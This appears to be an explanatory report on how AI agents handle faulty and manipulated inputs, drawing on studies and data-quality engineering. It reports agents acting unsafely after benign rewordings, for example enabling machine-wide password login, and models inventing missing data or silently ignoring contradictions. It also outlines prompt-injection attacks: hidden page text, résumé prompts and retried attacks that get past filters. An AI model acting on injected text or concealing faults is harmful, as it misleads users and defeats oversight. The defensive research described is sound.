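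*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the gap between the average and the worst case, with no attacker involved. The study tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks that had caused no harm in five ordinary runs. Another model then reworded each request up to ten times, learning from each failure. It had to keep the requests realistic and harmless. The search found unsafe behaviour for between 58% and 73% of its starting points with Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 68% and 82% with OpenAI's Operator. In one case, an agent setting up a restricted account switched on password login for the whole machine.

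These rates are probably too high, because human reviewers confirmed only about 80% of the harmful verdicts they checked. Five clean runs are also a weak baseline, since a task that causes harm a third of the time would pass all five runs about one time in eight. Even so, the gap is large, and honest users could have written any of these requests.

### Rare failures become common

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed text aimed at hijacking AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent's risk of meeting such text can be higher than that, because agents don't read pages at random and an attacker can put the text on a page that a particular agent is likely to open, such as a supplier's price list.

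The same thing happens with a filter. Suppose a filter catches 99% of faulty invoices, so one accident in 100 gets through. An attacker who can make 200 independent tries gets at least one past it with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The chance that at least one of 200 accidents gets through is also 87%, but the damage differs. On average two of the accidents pass, and they are probably ordinary ones that do little harm. The attacker designs every attempt to be worthwhile if it succeeds, and can then reuse the one that worked. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, it will let that text through every time.

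The programmer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless. That is right when a single success does irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, but too strong when each success does little harm, as with spam. The filter would have to catch about 99.995% of attacks to limit an attacker with 200 tries to a 1% chance of success.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong prompt injection attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for the later Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface. They come from the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026.

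| Model | Tries | Success if tries were independent | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

With safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 57.1% after 200 tries. This is lower than the average rate per try would imply if tries were independent, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all targets fail on 10% of tries and the other half never fail. The average success rate per try is 5%, which would imply 99% success after 100 independent tries, but the true figure is 50%. Calculating from the average rate overestimates success whenever the rate varies between targets. An attacker who learns from each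 failure raises the success rate again.

Some systems withstand many more attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack on Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times. Willison (2026) also reported on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and nobody succeeded. If those emails were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%.

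The emails were not a random sample. According to the organiser's account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, the assistant noted in its memory around the 500th email that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping messages as probable attacks, and the organiser had to restart it several times. A lone attacker sending one careful email on a quiet day would have met a less suspicious assistant. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

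### Old data, shared errors and published defences

A company can estimate next month's typing errors from last month's because the causes change slowly. Manipulation can change quickly because it follows incentives and fashion. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study that found hidden prompts in about 1% of résumés. Their numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, helped by online videos and free templates. Google scanned archives of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than three months earlier. A recruiter who budgeted for the problem based on a mid-2024 measurement would have set aside far too little within 18 months.

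People who manipulate inputs also copy from each other, so the errors they cause are not independent. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, and one appeared on more than 1,000 hosts. The true variety is probably greater, because the researchers searched for known phrases and would have missed unusual ones. Copying helps defenders a little, since one rule can block many attempts, but a template that gets past a filter at one company will probably get past the same filter everywhere else.

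Different systems also share weaknesses. Jones and colleagues took 117 rewordings that had caused harm in two Claude models and gave them to seven other agents. Each agent acted unsafely on 35% to 54% of them in at least one of three runs. This undermines a common argument for adding a second check, which assumes that the two checks fail independently. Two checkers that each miss 1% of faults would both miss one fault in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but one in 200 if half of the faults that get past the first also get past the second. An attacker who can test inputs against both will get past them more often still. Voting among sources has a similar weakness when one person can write to several of them.

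Announcing a new check does not change how often clerks mistype, but an attacker can learn from the announcement what to avoid. Anderson and Needham remarked that their own rules of good design help designers avoid pitfalls and equally help attackers find errors to exploit. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence it faces. A detector's score on older attacks may reveal little about how it will do against an adaptive one.

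Keeping the defence secret gives only partial protection. Staff leave, products leak, and an attacker who can see which inputs the system rejects can gradually work out the rule. Cryptographers therefore prefer to publish the method and keep only a key secret, which they can replace if it leaks.

### Checksums and authentication codes

A checksum is a short number computed from a file so that the receiver can tell whether the file arrived intact. CRC-32, a widely used one, treats the file as a long polynomial whose coefficients are its bits, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the 32-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. A thoroughly scrambled file produces the right remainder by chance with probability

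1 / 2^32 ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion

CRC-32 does better than this on some common faults, such as a single burst of errors up to 32 bits long, which it always catches. Engineers use such probabilities to choose between checksums. Sheinwald, Thaler and Cavanna (2002) did so for a protocol that carries disk traffic over networks, in *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations*.

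A CRC-32 checksum does not protect against forgery, because calculating it requires no secret. A person who changes the account number on an invoice can compute the matching checksum for the new version and attach it. The chance that the receiver misses the change then rises from one in four billion to certainty. Linux Magazine's *Checking data integrity with cksfv* recommends CRC-32 for detecting random errors, such as a misplaced bit, but not as a security tool.

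A longer checksum would not stop a forger. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, makes it practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash, but if the hash travels with the file, the forger can replace both. The check works only if the receiver gets the hash by a route the forger cannot alter.

A message authentication code closes this gap with a key that only the sender and the receiver know. The sender computes a tag from the message and the key together, and the receiver repeats the computation:

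tag = MAC(key, message)

Someone without the key can do little better than guess. Each guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, so an attacker has almost no chance of succeeding in 200 tries or even 200 billion. The 99% filter fails against repeated attempts because it misses often enough for an attacker to find an input that gets through. A digital signature gives similar protection without a shared secret, since the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

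The code protects only the data it covers. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the value on each token but not the tariff. People could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost indefinitely. A British bank encrypted the PIN on its cash cards without linking it to the account number. A criminal wrote other people's account numbers onto his own card and withdrew their money with his own PIN.

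An invoice could fail in the same way if the tag covered the amount but not the bank account. If the tag left out the invoice number and date, someone could resend last month's genuine invoice with a valid tag. Anderson and Needham recommend explicitness, meaning that a message should itself state whatever its meaning depends on, such as who is paying whom, for what and when.

Authentication also establishes only who produced a message. A supplier who types the wrong amount sends it with a valid tag, and so does a thief who has taken over the supplier's computer.

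### Error detectors trained on ordinary runs

A detector trained only on accidental errors faces the same difficulty as the checksum. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested this in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, using hidden-state probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). They trained the probes on runs that contained ordinary mistakes but no attacks, to predict just before a tool call whether the call would be wrong. They then scored the probes on held-out tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three adversarial conditions.

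The probe was compared with three simple measures of uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens while it writes the call. The log-probability score is higher when the tokens the model wrote were less probable. Self-consistency uncertainty is higher when four attempts at the same step disagree.

The results are scores for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. The table shows results for the largest of the three models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

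| Condition | Probe | Entropy | Log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |

The probe fell from 0.695 in ordinary runs to 0.431 under the system override attack, which is worse than chance, while the simple scores held steady or improved. A company that had tested the probe only on ordinary runs would have had no warning of this drop. But the probe did slightly better under the other two attacks than in ordinary runs, so a detector trained on accidental errors does not always fail against deliberate manipulation.

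The statistics support a narrow conclusion. Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons between the probe and the simple scores, across three models, four conditions and two measures of performance. With so many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so they required stronger evidence from each. Only six comparisons remained significant, all for this model under system override. A second analysis excluded a zero difference in 22 of the 72.

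Both methods compare the probe with another score in the same condition, and neither tests the drop from 0.695 to 0.431. The evidence that the probe did worse than entropy under system override is therefore stronger than the evidence that the attack caused the drop. The other two models also had their lowest probe scores under system override, at 0.621 and 0.575, which makes a real effect more plausible.

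The simple scores in this experiment still worked when the data changed, but this doesn't show that entropy is safe against attackers. Nobody designed an attack to keep the model's entropy low while it made the wrong call. A change in the data is easier to handle than someone who knows about the scores and is trying to beat them.

### Cases that are hard to classify

An employee forwards an invoice to an AI assistant and writes, "Ignore what I said earlier and just get this paid today." The employee means an earlier remark about waiting until Friday, but the assistant also ignores the company's rule on second approvals and pays the invoice. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases unintentional prompt injection. The term covers badly worded requests that override a system's rules, and long conversations in which the model gradually drifts from its instructions.

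Chhabra and colleagues argue that deliberate injection needs its own protective measures, such as sanitisation, monitoring of tool use and anomaly detection. The distinction between error and manipulation matters less in this example than their argument suggests, because a payment tool that blocks any large payment without a second approval stops both careless employees and fraudsters, whichever of them wrote the sentence.

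Promotional text is harder to deal with because it may contain no instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a research paper containing the claim that experts widely regard it as the best work in its field, which biases an AI reviewer towards a favourable verdict. This effect is accidental if the author wrote the claim to impress human readers, but it is manipulation if the author knew that an AI would read the paper. The words and the harm are the same in both cases, so a reviewer that ignores unsupported praise handles both.

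The location of a text can be better evidence of its purpose than its wording. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so whoever put them there was evidently not writing for people. But text written for machines need not be hostile. Google found some site owners who told AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others who only wanted to keep AI agents away. Both groups chose their words for the effect on an AI system, so the definition of manipulation covers what they wrote even when it benefits the reader.

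Most of the suspicious phrases in Google's first searches were passages in research papers and articles about prompt injection, not attacks. Khodayari and colleagues likewise confirmed only about half of their 31,206 candidates.

Stale data can become manipulation without anyone changing it. Suppose a supplier lowers its prices, notices that a customer's database still has the old ones, and sends no correction. The customer's AI assistant then keeps approving the higher amounts. An expiry date on each price would catch the old prices equally well whether they remained through deliberate silence or honest neglect.

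The pattern over many records may still reveal a motive. If outdated prices arose from neglect alone, some would favour the supplier and some the customer. If all of 20 outdated prices favour the supplier, and either direction was equally likely, the odds against that are about a million to one. But when prices are falling generally, the two directions are not equally likely, because every outdated price is too high and so favours the supplier. A supplier that promptly corrects the errors that hurt it but is slow to correct the others would also produce this pattern without planning it.

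### When intent matters for the defence

Limits on what a system may do address the effect of a bad input, whatever its cause. A cap on payments, a second approval and a way to reverse a transfer work the same whether a thief or a tired clerk supplied the wrong account number. Comparing a claim with a reliable record also works the same in both cases.

Intent matters more for how to respond when a check fails. The usual response to a damaged file is to request it again, which is sensible for a noisy connection but gives an attacker another try. Asking the sender to confirm a figure usually corrects an honest mistake, but a fraudster will confirm the false one. A detailed error message that helps an honest supplier fix an invoice also helps a dishonest one get closer to passing. Limiting retries and sending the details only to a known contact delays honest suppliers a little and removes most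 of the attacker's advantage.

A year without losses is also good evidence about accidents if conditions stay the same, but weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because attackers may not have noticed the system yet or may have been waiting for it to handle larger sums.

A designer can rarely observe intent but usually knows who can change an input and what they could gain by doing so. A company can reasonably plan for the average error of a scale in a locked warehouse. When it receives bank details by email, it should plan for the worst change the sender could make, because any stranger can send false details and profit from them.

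## Checking data for accidental errors before the model reads it

Ordinary data checks work best on inputs that nobody has much reason to falsify, such as readings from the locked warehouse scale. A company can arrange these checks as a pipeline, a fixed series that each record goes through before the assistant reads it.

Companies developed this approach to protect machine-learning systems from bad data. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Amazon for writing "unit tests" for data, modelled on the small tests that programmers write for code. An engineer declares what the data should look like, for example that no customer number is missing, and the software works out how to check it. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), from Google, argues that errors in the input data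 can cancel out any benefit from faster or more accurate algorithms.

### An invoice with three faults

Suppose a company orders 40 cartons at 25 euros each and 20 rolls of tape at 10 euros each, for a total of 1,200 euros. The supplier's invoice has three errors. It gives the currency as US dollars, and it lists the cartons twice, which brings the total to 2,200. It also has an account number that the supplier stopped using last spring, and the company's database has the same old number.

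The pipeline starts with a schema, which might require an invoice number, a supplier, a date, a currency, at least one line, a total and an account number, each of the right type. The faulty invoice meets all these requirements. The required fields can depend on the record. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a product catalogue in which a shoe needs a size but a notebook doesn't.

The next checks cover ranges, units and codes. The total is below the company's limit of 10,000, and "USD" is on the list of valid currencies. European account numbers contain two check digits, computed from the rest of the number, which reveal any single mistyped digit. The old account number passes because the supplier typed it correctly. Units need their own field. A range check will usually catch a weight entered in grams instead of kilograms, but it may well miss one in pounds, which is only 2.2 times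 too high.

The pipeline then compares related fields. The line amounts add up to the total because the total includes the repeated line. A check for duplicates finds that line, and a comparison with the purchase order finds the extra cartons and the wrong currency. The account number matches the one on file.

The last check on the single invoice is how recently someone confirmed the supplier's details. If each supplier record includes that date, the company can set a limit of, say, 12 months. Bank details last confirmed 30 months ago would fail. Most old account numbers still work, so a failure doesn't show that the number is wrong, but it is a reason to ask the supplier.

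| Check | Wrong currency | Repeated line | Old account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields and types | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Ranges, code lists, check digits | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lines add up to the total | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No repeated lines | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Comparison with purchase order | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Comparison with account on file | Missed | Missed | Missed |
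| Age of the supplier record | Missed | Missed | Flagged as doubtful |

Only the duplicate check caught a fault using the invoice alone. The other successful checks needed a purchase order or a confirmation date that someone had recorded earlier.

### Comparing a batch with the past

Some faults show up only across many records. If a software update made every invoice from one supplier arrive in dollars, the mix of currencies would change. Drift is a change of this kind between a reference period and a new batch. One common measure is the population stability index:

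PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of category i in the reference period and aᵢ its share in the new batch. Suppose 90% of invoices used to be in euros and 10% in other currencies, and this week the shares are 80% and 20%. Then

PSI = (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8/0.9) + (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.012 + 0.069 = 0.081

Credit analysts conventionally treat a PSI below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one. The company may be wrong to ignore this week's figure, as that rule suggests. In a batch of 200 invoices, 40 are in other currencies when the company expects about 20, and chance almost never produces a gap that large. In a batch of 30, there are six instead of three, which happens by chance about 7% of the time. The PSI is the same in both cases, so a sensible threshold depends on batch size.

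The threshold also determines how many false alerts staff receive, and people who receive too many tend to stop reading them. In an example by Schelter and colleagues, the system issues a warning when the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error at more than four. If these counts followed a bell curve, ordinary variation would trigger the warning about once in 370 batches and the error about once in 16,000. A company that tracked 50 such statistics every day would get a false warning about once a week, and more often in practice, because holidays and month-ends produce large swings.

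Drift does not prove error, because the company may have found an American supplier. Data can also be wrong without drifting, for example if a scale has always read 2% too high.

A statistic can also miss a change that matters to the model. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) added typing errors to exam questions and used a standard statistical test to compare word frequencies before and after. On one exam the test showed no sign of change (p = 0.975), although the same kind of error lowered one model's accuracy on a similar exam by 10.6%. The test was a poor choice for this purpose because it compared how often words occurred and largely ignored which words they were.

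### What to do with a record that fails

The company can accept a record that fails a check, repair it, quarantine it (hold it back while the rest of the batch goes ahead) or ask someone about it. Automatic repair is safe when only one correction is possible, as when software rewrites "3 March 2026" in the standard date format. The company should ask about the currency on the invoice, because the supplier may have typed the wrong code next to the right amount or may really have billed in dollars, and the two explanations lead to different payments.

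A pipeline that only warns the model about errors in a record probably gives up much of the benefit of repairing them. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) tested both approaches with 154 questions about tables that contained errors. Marking the errors changed the models' accuracy only slightly, and the effect was statistically uncertain. Supplying a repaired table produced much larger gains for models that answered by writing code. People had reviewed those repairs, so automatic ones would probably help less.

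### Checks that language models write

Writing the rules takes time and knowledge of the data. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (2026) describes two widely used tools. Deequ grew out of the Amazon system, while Great Expectations offers a library of ready-made rules and produces readable reports. With both tools, a person traditionally decides what to check. Newer systems have a language model draft the rules, which ordinary software then runs.

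Language models draft fairly good rules for checking data. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), between 87% and 100% of the generated rules ran without failing, provided the model received the rule names and valid parameters. On new data the rules found 87% of errors on average, but only 58% and 67% for two types of error that take several forms. Telling the models the type of error and the column it was in raised the F1 score by 0.33 on average, compared with showing them only the faulty values. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. The models are therefore more useful for turning a known problem into a check than for finding problems nobody has noticed.

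A rule can also run without errors but make no sense. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) presents rules that a model wrote for a table of tissue samples. One of them requires the score for normal nucleoli to be lower than the score for mitoses (cell divisions). This has no obvious medical reason, so someone who knows the data would need to review the rule before it is used. *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (2025) has the model build decision trees, which make such reviews easier because a person can follow the steps that led to each flag.

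General rules also fail to account for how each program uses the data. In an example from *PrismaDV* (2026), an invented company's automatic tests miss a dependency between two columns that crashes one program, and flag values that its other programs handle without trouble. The PrismaDV system therefore uses a language model to read the code of each program that will use the data, infer what the code assumes and write checks for those assumptions. According to *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), which demonstrates the same system, PrismaDV then discards any check that fails on the sample data. This removes many bad checks, but if the sample already contains a fault, it also removes the check that would have caught it. The method would be hard to apply to the invoice assistant, because no code lists what a language model assumes about an invoice.

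*A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) concludes that language models are not yet reliable enough for this work. The paper's assessment is not neutral, because it proposes an alternative, but the alternative is sensible. Experts fill in the blanks in standard sentences, and software turns each sentence into a check in a predictable way.

### What typing errors do to the model

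The body of an email has no schema, and some of its words will be misspelt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of surface noise affects models' accuracy. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, then compared each model's accuracy on the altered and original questions. The alterations included word-level noise (such as typos, missing small words and extra spaces), padding (characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt), and paraphrases written by another model, GPT-4o.

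| Model | Points lost, word-level noise | Points lost, padding | Points lost, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

These figures overstate the usual loss, because each one comes from the most harmful kind of noise in its group. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better in its normal mode. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more robust.

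Step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three kinds of word-level noise, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Studies differ on whether larger models cope better. Romanou and colleagues argue that scale doesn't solve the problem, and Kodavali and Singh, who tested 12 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, found no clear link between size and robustness. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a mild advantage for larger models in two of three model families. They simulated typing slips on the keyboards of 12 languages. The table shows the share of its score each model lost with about one typo per ten words.

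| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. In *Brittlebench*, the loss from word-level noise falls steadily with size within the Qwen3 family, from 9.3 points to 7.5, and it falls from 9.4 to 7.1 between the two Llama 3.1 models. Larger models usually start from higher accuracy, so their losses shrink even more as a share of their score. Kodavali and Singh mostly compared models from different families, which differ in training as well as size. Phi-3.5-mini had the 10.6% loss, and the larger Phi-4 had the biggest drop on a test of multistep reasoning, 9.8%. Kodavali and Singh suspect that both models learned from text that was too clean. Size therefore seems to help a little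 within a family, but differences in training can easily outweigh that benefit.

The effect of typos also depends on the language and the task. With one typo per ten words, the Gemma models scored 2% better in English, presumably by chance, and 12% worse in Russian. The Qwen models scored 17.5% worse in Bengali. Typos lowered scores much more on mathematical reasoning than on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

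These results may not apply to invoices, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept typos out of numbers. A model can usually interpret "cartoms" correctly, but it can't detect that an amount of 1,250 should be 1,520.

### Correcting spelling and re-reading scans

A spelling corrector looks for the word w that best explains what someone typed. The classic method picks the word with the highest value of

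P(w) × P(typed text | w)

The first factor is how common the word is, and the second is how likely someone who meant w is to type that text. "Cartoms" becomes "cartons" because the word is common on invoices and N is next to M on the keyboard. The same reasoning can wrongly change a supplier's name from Smyth to Smith because Smith is more common.

A spelling corrector that rarely changes a correct word can still add more errors than it removes. If a document of 1,000 words contains 10 misspellings, a corrector that fixes nine of them but wrongly changes 1% of the correct words leaves about 11 errors. The new errors are also harder to find, since a misspelling usually looks wrong but "Smyth" changed to "Smith" does not. It is therefore safer to exclude names, codes and numbers from correction and to keep the original text.

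Capable models can often read misspelt text without help. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, added typos to 100 law exam questions, and GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt asked only for the answer. The typos still generally lowered accuracy in the three small models they tested. Having another model rewrite the text first is not a reliable fix, because the worst of the paraphrases in *Brittlebench* lowered GPT-5's score by almost six points.

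Optical character recognition software, which turns scanned pages into text, may confuse 0 with O, or 1 with 7. It usually gives each character a confidence score. The pipeline can have a different program reread fields with low scores, or rescan the page at a higher resolution, and accept a value only if both readings agree. This catches many random errors, but a smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8 may cause the same mistake in both readings.

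Check digits show that an account number was misread, but not which digit is wrong. Software could try changing one digit at a time until the check passes, but often more than one such change works, so it may choose a valid number that belongs to someone else. The payment, which the failed check would have stopped, would then go to that person.

A language model can misread a table even when the text is clean. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) distinguishes between quoting a wrong value and leaving out a relevant part of the table. It attributes many of these errors to the fact that tables are dense and their neighbouring cells look alike. If the model quotes a price from the wrong row, a range check on its answer would probably not catch the error, because the value is still a real price.

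### Implausible readings in a control room

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built checks of this kind into an assistant that answers electricity network operators' questions using measurements and simulations of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses which tool to call, but ordinary software computes the results, summarises them and inserts every number into the answer. The model never receives the raw measurement series and can refer to a number only by its label.

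The software compares the number of readings in the period the operator asked about with the number it expects. It also reports repeated timestamps and values that are not finite numbers. If more than half of the expected readings are missing, the operator gets an error report instead of an answer. For hourly data over one day, 13 readings out of 24 would be enough for an answer, although the day's peak might lie in one of the 11 missing hours. In the simulations, missing measurements stay missing and are never replaced with zeros. When the software considers a result invalid, implausible or incomplete, it adds a line about data quality to the answer.

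The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each. Corrupted values reached the operator only in summaries the software had flagged. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one task used implausible outliers and only one used non-numeric values. Five runs of a task without a failure are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, by the formula the study applies to its other safety rules. The researchers also don't state what makes a value implausible, so another operator could not copy that check.

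The evidence on missing data is stronger. When the researchers removed the protective software and let the same model answer directly, it invented values in all 30 runs where the data was missing. With the software in place, 47 of 50 such runs succeeded. In the other three, the model said the data was unavailable without first looking for it, which is a much less dangerous mistake than inventing values. The software's checks on each request took only 12 to 16 milliseconds.

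The assistant's remaining errors were harder to detect. In 11 of 310 runs on routine questions, the model called the wrong tool or asked for the wrong data. In one case, the operator wanted the next day's electricity demand forecast, and the model retrieved the generation forecast instead. The number was genuine, recent and plausible, and none of the data checks flagged it. An attentive operator could have noticed the mistake because the answer included its source.

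Schelter and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a red product. A check can reject "XL" as its colour but will accept "blue", which is a valid colour. Similarly, if the supplier delivers only 38 of the 40 cartons that the company ordered but bills for all 40, the invoice adds up, matches the purchase order and looks like every other invoice. The company will find the error only if someone counted the cartons.

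## Whether the model can notice bad inputs itself

Suppose the warehouse did count the cartons, and its delivery note for 38 is in the assistant's mailbox. To pay the right amount by itself, the assistant has to notice that something may be wrong, find the note, and pay for 38 cartons instead of 40. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed about 51% of the time. The assistant should also clearly warn a clerk, who can fix what the assistant can't. A model can succeed at some of these four steps and fail at others, as models in *PHRBENCH* did when they corrected a false hint and still answered wrongly.

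### Suspecting a fault and answering anyway

Early reasoning models often recognised that a question was faulty but answered it anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o then checked the models' reasoning step by step and marked any doubt that the problem had a solution.

| Model | Doubted the problem while reasoning | Declined to answer or asked for the number |
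|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on R1's answers | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 16.0% |

The models usually began to doubt the question within the first four steps, but they kept writing, rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. Five models without reasoning training wrote far less and declined 44% to 55% of the school problems. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, declined 56%, so reasoning does not necessarily cause this failure.

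Contradictions had a similar effect. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematics problems with errors in the premises or in a partly worked solution. One problem said that a skein of yarn was 364 yards long and that Mariah used a quarter of one, but also that she used 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction while reasoning, decided to ignore the quarter, and did not mention the contradiction in its answer.

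The models reported between 4% and 40.5% of the errors unprompted, and between 53.5% and 77.9% when the prompt told them to check the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4% to 74%, so it could find most of the errors but rarely looked for them or mentioned them unprompted. The instruction may also make models report errors in sound problems. The study did not measure this, because the researchers added the instruction only to faulty problems, so a model that reported an error in every problem would have scored perfectly.

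Newer models still have this weakness, though some much less than others. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions, some neutral and some that took the claim for granted. Models available in December 2025 failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims even with reasoning switched on. When the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. The researchers read 240 of the failures by two open models and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning for 57% of them.

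Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but part of that gain can come from models disagreeing more often with all claims, true or false. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 55% to 67%, while its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

The model-comparison site Arena describes a test of early-2026 models on 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. In May 2026 the test's public repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added results for the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions and partly challenged another 39. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores, and it lowered them in several model families.

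Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead warrants some caution because it was also one of the three judges. The test also gives full marks only to a model that refuses to engage with the question. A critique on a personal site, ashitaorbis' *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the scores therefore reflect a style of answering as well as the ability to detect nonsense. Still, the range among recent models, from 13% to 91%, is too wide to come from style alone and suggests that developers can train models to object.

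Training can also make a model worse at noticing bad inputs. If every training problem has an answer, the model learns to always give one. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained Qwen3-8B only on solvable problems and rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 84% to 94%, but its score for handling problems with missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The larger Qwen3-14B fell further, from 29.2 to 5.3. Llama 3.1 8B rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2, but its starting score was so low that it had little room to fall.

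### Asking, declining and the cost of doubt

A model that suspects a fault can ask a clarifying question or decline to answer. Tong and colleagues distinguish five possible responses and assign each a reward. Their scheme would apply to an invoice that lists cartons at 25 euros each but omits the quantity.

| Response | In the invoice task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "How many cartons did you receive?" | 1.0 |
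| Gives a conditional answer | "25 euros times the number received" | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "I can't work out the total" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 40 cartons, 1,000 euros" | −0.3 |
| Assumes silently | "1,000 euros" | −1.0 |

The penalty for a stated assumption is debatable. It makes sense when the task is a payment, but less so when the task is a draft report, because a reader can see the assumption and correct it.

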